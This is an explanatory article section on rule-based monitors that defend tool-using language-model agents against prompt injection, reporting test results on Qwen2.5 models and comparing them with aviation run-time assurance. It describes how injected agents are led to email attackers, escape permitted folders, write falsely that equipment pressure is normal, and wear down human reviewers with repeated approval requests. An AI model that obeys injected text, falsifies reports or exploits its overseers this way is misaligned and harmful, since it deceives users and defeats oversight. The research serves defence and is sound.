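### Four sets of rules against the same attacks

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much the quality of the rules matters. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools that send email, change files and adjust industrial equipment, and wrote four sets of rules of rising strictness:

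- The loosest set only lists which tools the agent may use.
- The next adds simple checks on how the agent uses each tool, such as who receives an email.
- A hardened version closes known loopholes in those checks.
- The strictest set grants only the permissions that the user's current task needs, and restricts where confidential data can go.

The team then tried 33 variants of harmful actions on each set. Some added an attacker's address to a list of legitimate recipients, and others used a file path that led out of the permitted folder. This test ran the rules as real code, with no language model involved.

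In a separate test, the team applied the rules to two real models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and with 7 billion parameters. Each model faced 156 attacks under each set of rules. The last two columns show how often the attacker's goal was carried out.

| Rules | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 66% | 86% |
| List of tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
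| Simple checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task permissions | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The simple and hardened checks did about equally well with the real models, even though the simple ones admitted three times as many variants. Those runs used a fixed set of attacks, with no search for loopholes in the rules. An attacker who tried variants would find that the simple checks admit more of them, much as adaptive attackers found weaknesses in published detectors.

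The strictest rules worked even though the models were easy to fool. With these rules in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attacks and the larger one in 84%, but the monitor blocked nearly all of these actions. It also blocked unauthorised actions that the smaller model attempted by mistake when nobody was attacking, and raised that model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 50% to 71%.

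This success is partly due to the test's design. The permissions in the strictest set match the definition of an authorised action that the team used for scoring, so the rules could hardly miss an attack of a kind they covered. A real developer has no such definition to work from. Both models are also small by current standards, and Aljumaily and colleagues say their results don't apply to frontier models.

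The team simulated situations it had not tried with real models. In one, the model always obeys the attacker and tries every variant. The strictest rules let through 23.1% of these attacks, but none of the severe ones, and the average harm was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10. Asking a person to approve actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the average harm to 0.26. If each rule had only an 80% chance of being present, the average harm without human review rose to 1.62.

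A simulated human reviewer with no fixed rules failed completely, because the model could keep asking for approval until the reviewer made a mistake. A fixed limit of one approval request per task cut the success rate of severe attacks from 100% to 17.3%. These figures depend on assumed rather than measured rates of human error and fatigue.

### Permitted actions with false content

With the real models, the strictest rules let through 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. All 14 targeted a single task, in which the agent had to write a report on the pressure in some equipment. The injected instruction was to report falsely that the pressure was normal. The user had asked for a report, and the agent wrote it to the right file, so the false report broke no rule.

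The 7.7% is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed elsewhere. It depends on the mix of tasks, just as a filter's average penetration depends on the mix of particles that reaches it. If the 156 attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task faced 12, and the larger model failed every time on the pressure report and never on anything else. An agent that mostly writes reports would do far worse than 7.7%, and one that never writes any might do better.

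Garby and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their own system. It failed in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both times when a user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The system let the agent treat some untrusted data as trusted so that it could complete such tasks. Without that exception, the monitor blocked the attack but would also have blocked payment of a legitimate bill. *CapLite* describes an injection in a travel review that needs no tool, because it is only meant to make the agent include a particular sentence in its answer to the user.

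Stricter checks on recipients or file names can't stop these attacks, because stopping them requires judging whether the content is true or harmful. Sometimes a developer can avoid the problem by leaving less to the model. For example, ordinary code could copy the pressure reading straight from the sensor into the report, though it couldn't write a summary of why the pressure had changed.

A learned check can help stop attacks that the rules miss. Aljumaily and colleagues combined the strictest rules with marked untrusted text and a language model that looked for injections. This combination stopped every attack on both models, including the false reports. The smaller model then completed only 44% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% under the rules alone, while the larger model completed no fewer than before. Without the rules, the learned defences still stopped every attack on the larger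 model. But the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the detector would probably get some false reports past it, though the rules would still limit what else that attacker could do.

### A simple monitor that can take over an aircraft

Aircraft engineers use a related design called run-time assurance. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a version called Simplex, in which a complicated controller runs a machine while a simple monitor checks the machine's condition. The monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the machine leaves the range from which that controller can recover. Engineers can then rely on the monitor and the backup without verifying everything the complicated controller might do, even if it is a neural network. The standard ASTM F3269 sets out this approach for aircraft. In 2022, Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues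 reported on a flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network with run-time assurance. Work on certification continues, and in 2019 the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint effort to develop standards for machine learning in aviation.

An aircraft's monitor can measure height, speed and distance, and physics determines how much room the backup needs to recover. A monitor on an office agent can measure the size of a payment but not whether a report is true. But the office agent has an easier fallback, since refusing to send an email rarely hurts anyone, whereas an aircraft must keep flying. An agent that controls industrial equipment is closer to the aircraft, because refusing to open a valve can be as dangerous as opening the wrong one.
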